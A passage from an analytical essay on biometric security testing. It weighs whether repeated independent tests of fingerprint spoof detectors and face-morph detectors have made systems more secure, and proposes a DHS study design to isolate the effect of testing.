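The five premises don't depend on such figures, because most of the evidence for them comes from universities and public bodies. Those organisations also want funding, but they published results that vendors would have preferred to keep private. Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt claims about which certificate a company needs, and how often, than to doubt that untested systems have weaknesses. iProov's chief technology officer, Dominic Forrest, conceded in the webinar that "no single certification or test tells the full story".

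### Whether repeated testing has improved security

Repeated tests have clearly revealed weaknesses that earlier tests missed. The evidence that they also made systems more secure is much weaker.

Fingerprints provide the most direct example. By 2023, LivDet's winning detector caught nearly all the ScreenSpoof fakes on the disclosed scanners, so the 2021 test may well have prompted developers to work on the problem. But the 2021 and 2023 winners were different teams, and JIIOV's detector later got much worse at catching these fakes, so if the competition did lead to improvements, not every developer made them or they didn't last.

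Secunet's morph detector improved greatly while the company was submitting versions to NIST. Other developers could use the same test, yet in 2022 none came close to secunet's results, so access to the test can't fully explain the improvement. Years of independent testing also did little to improve face matchers' resistance to morphs, perhaps because buyers paid more attention to ordinary accuracy.

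Testing could also improve security without any vendor improving its product, if buyers used the results to avoid the worst products. This has been difficult so far because DHS has used aliases in its results, but Biometric Update suggests that some buyers could require vendors to take part in the tests once DHS publishes names. Researchers could then check whether weak products lose customers or improve.

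To isolate the effect of testing, DHS could give some vendors detailed results after each round and others only a pass or fail. It could then compare the two groups on attacks that neither had seen. Nobody appears to have published such a study, or one comparing fraud rates at similar companies that differ in how often they test.
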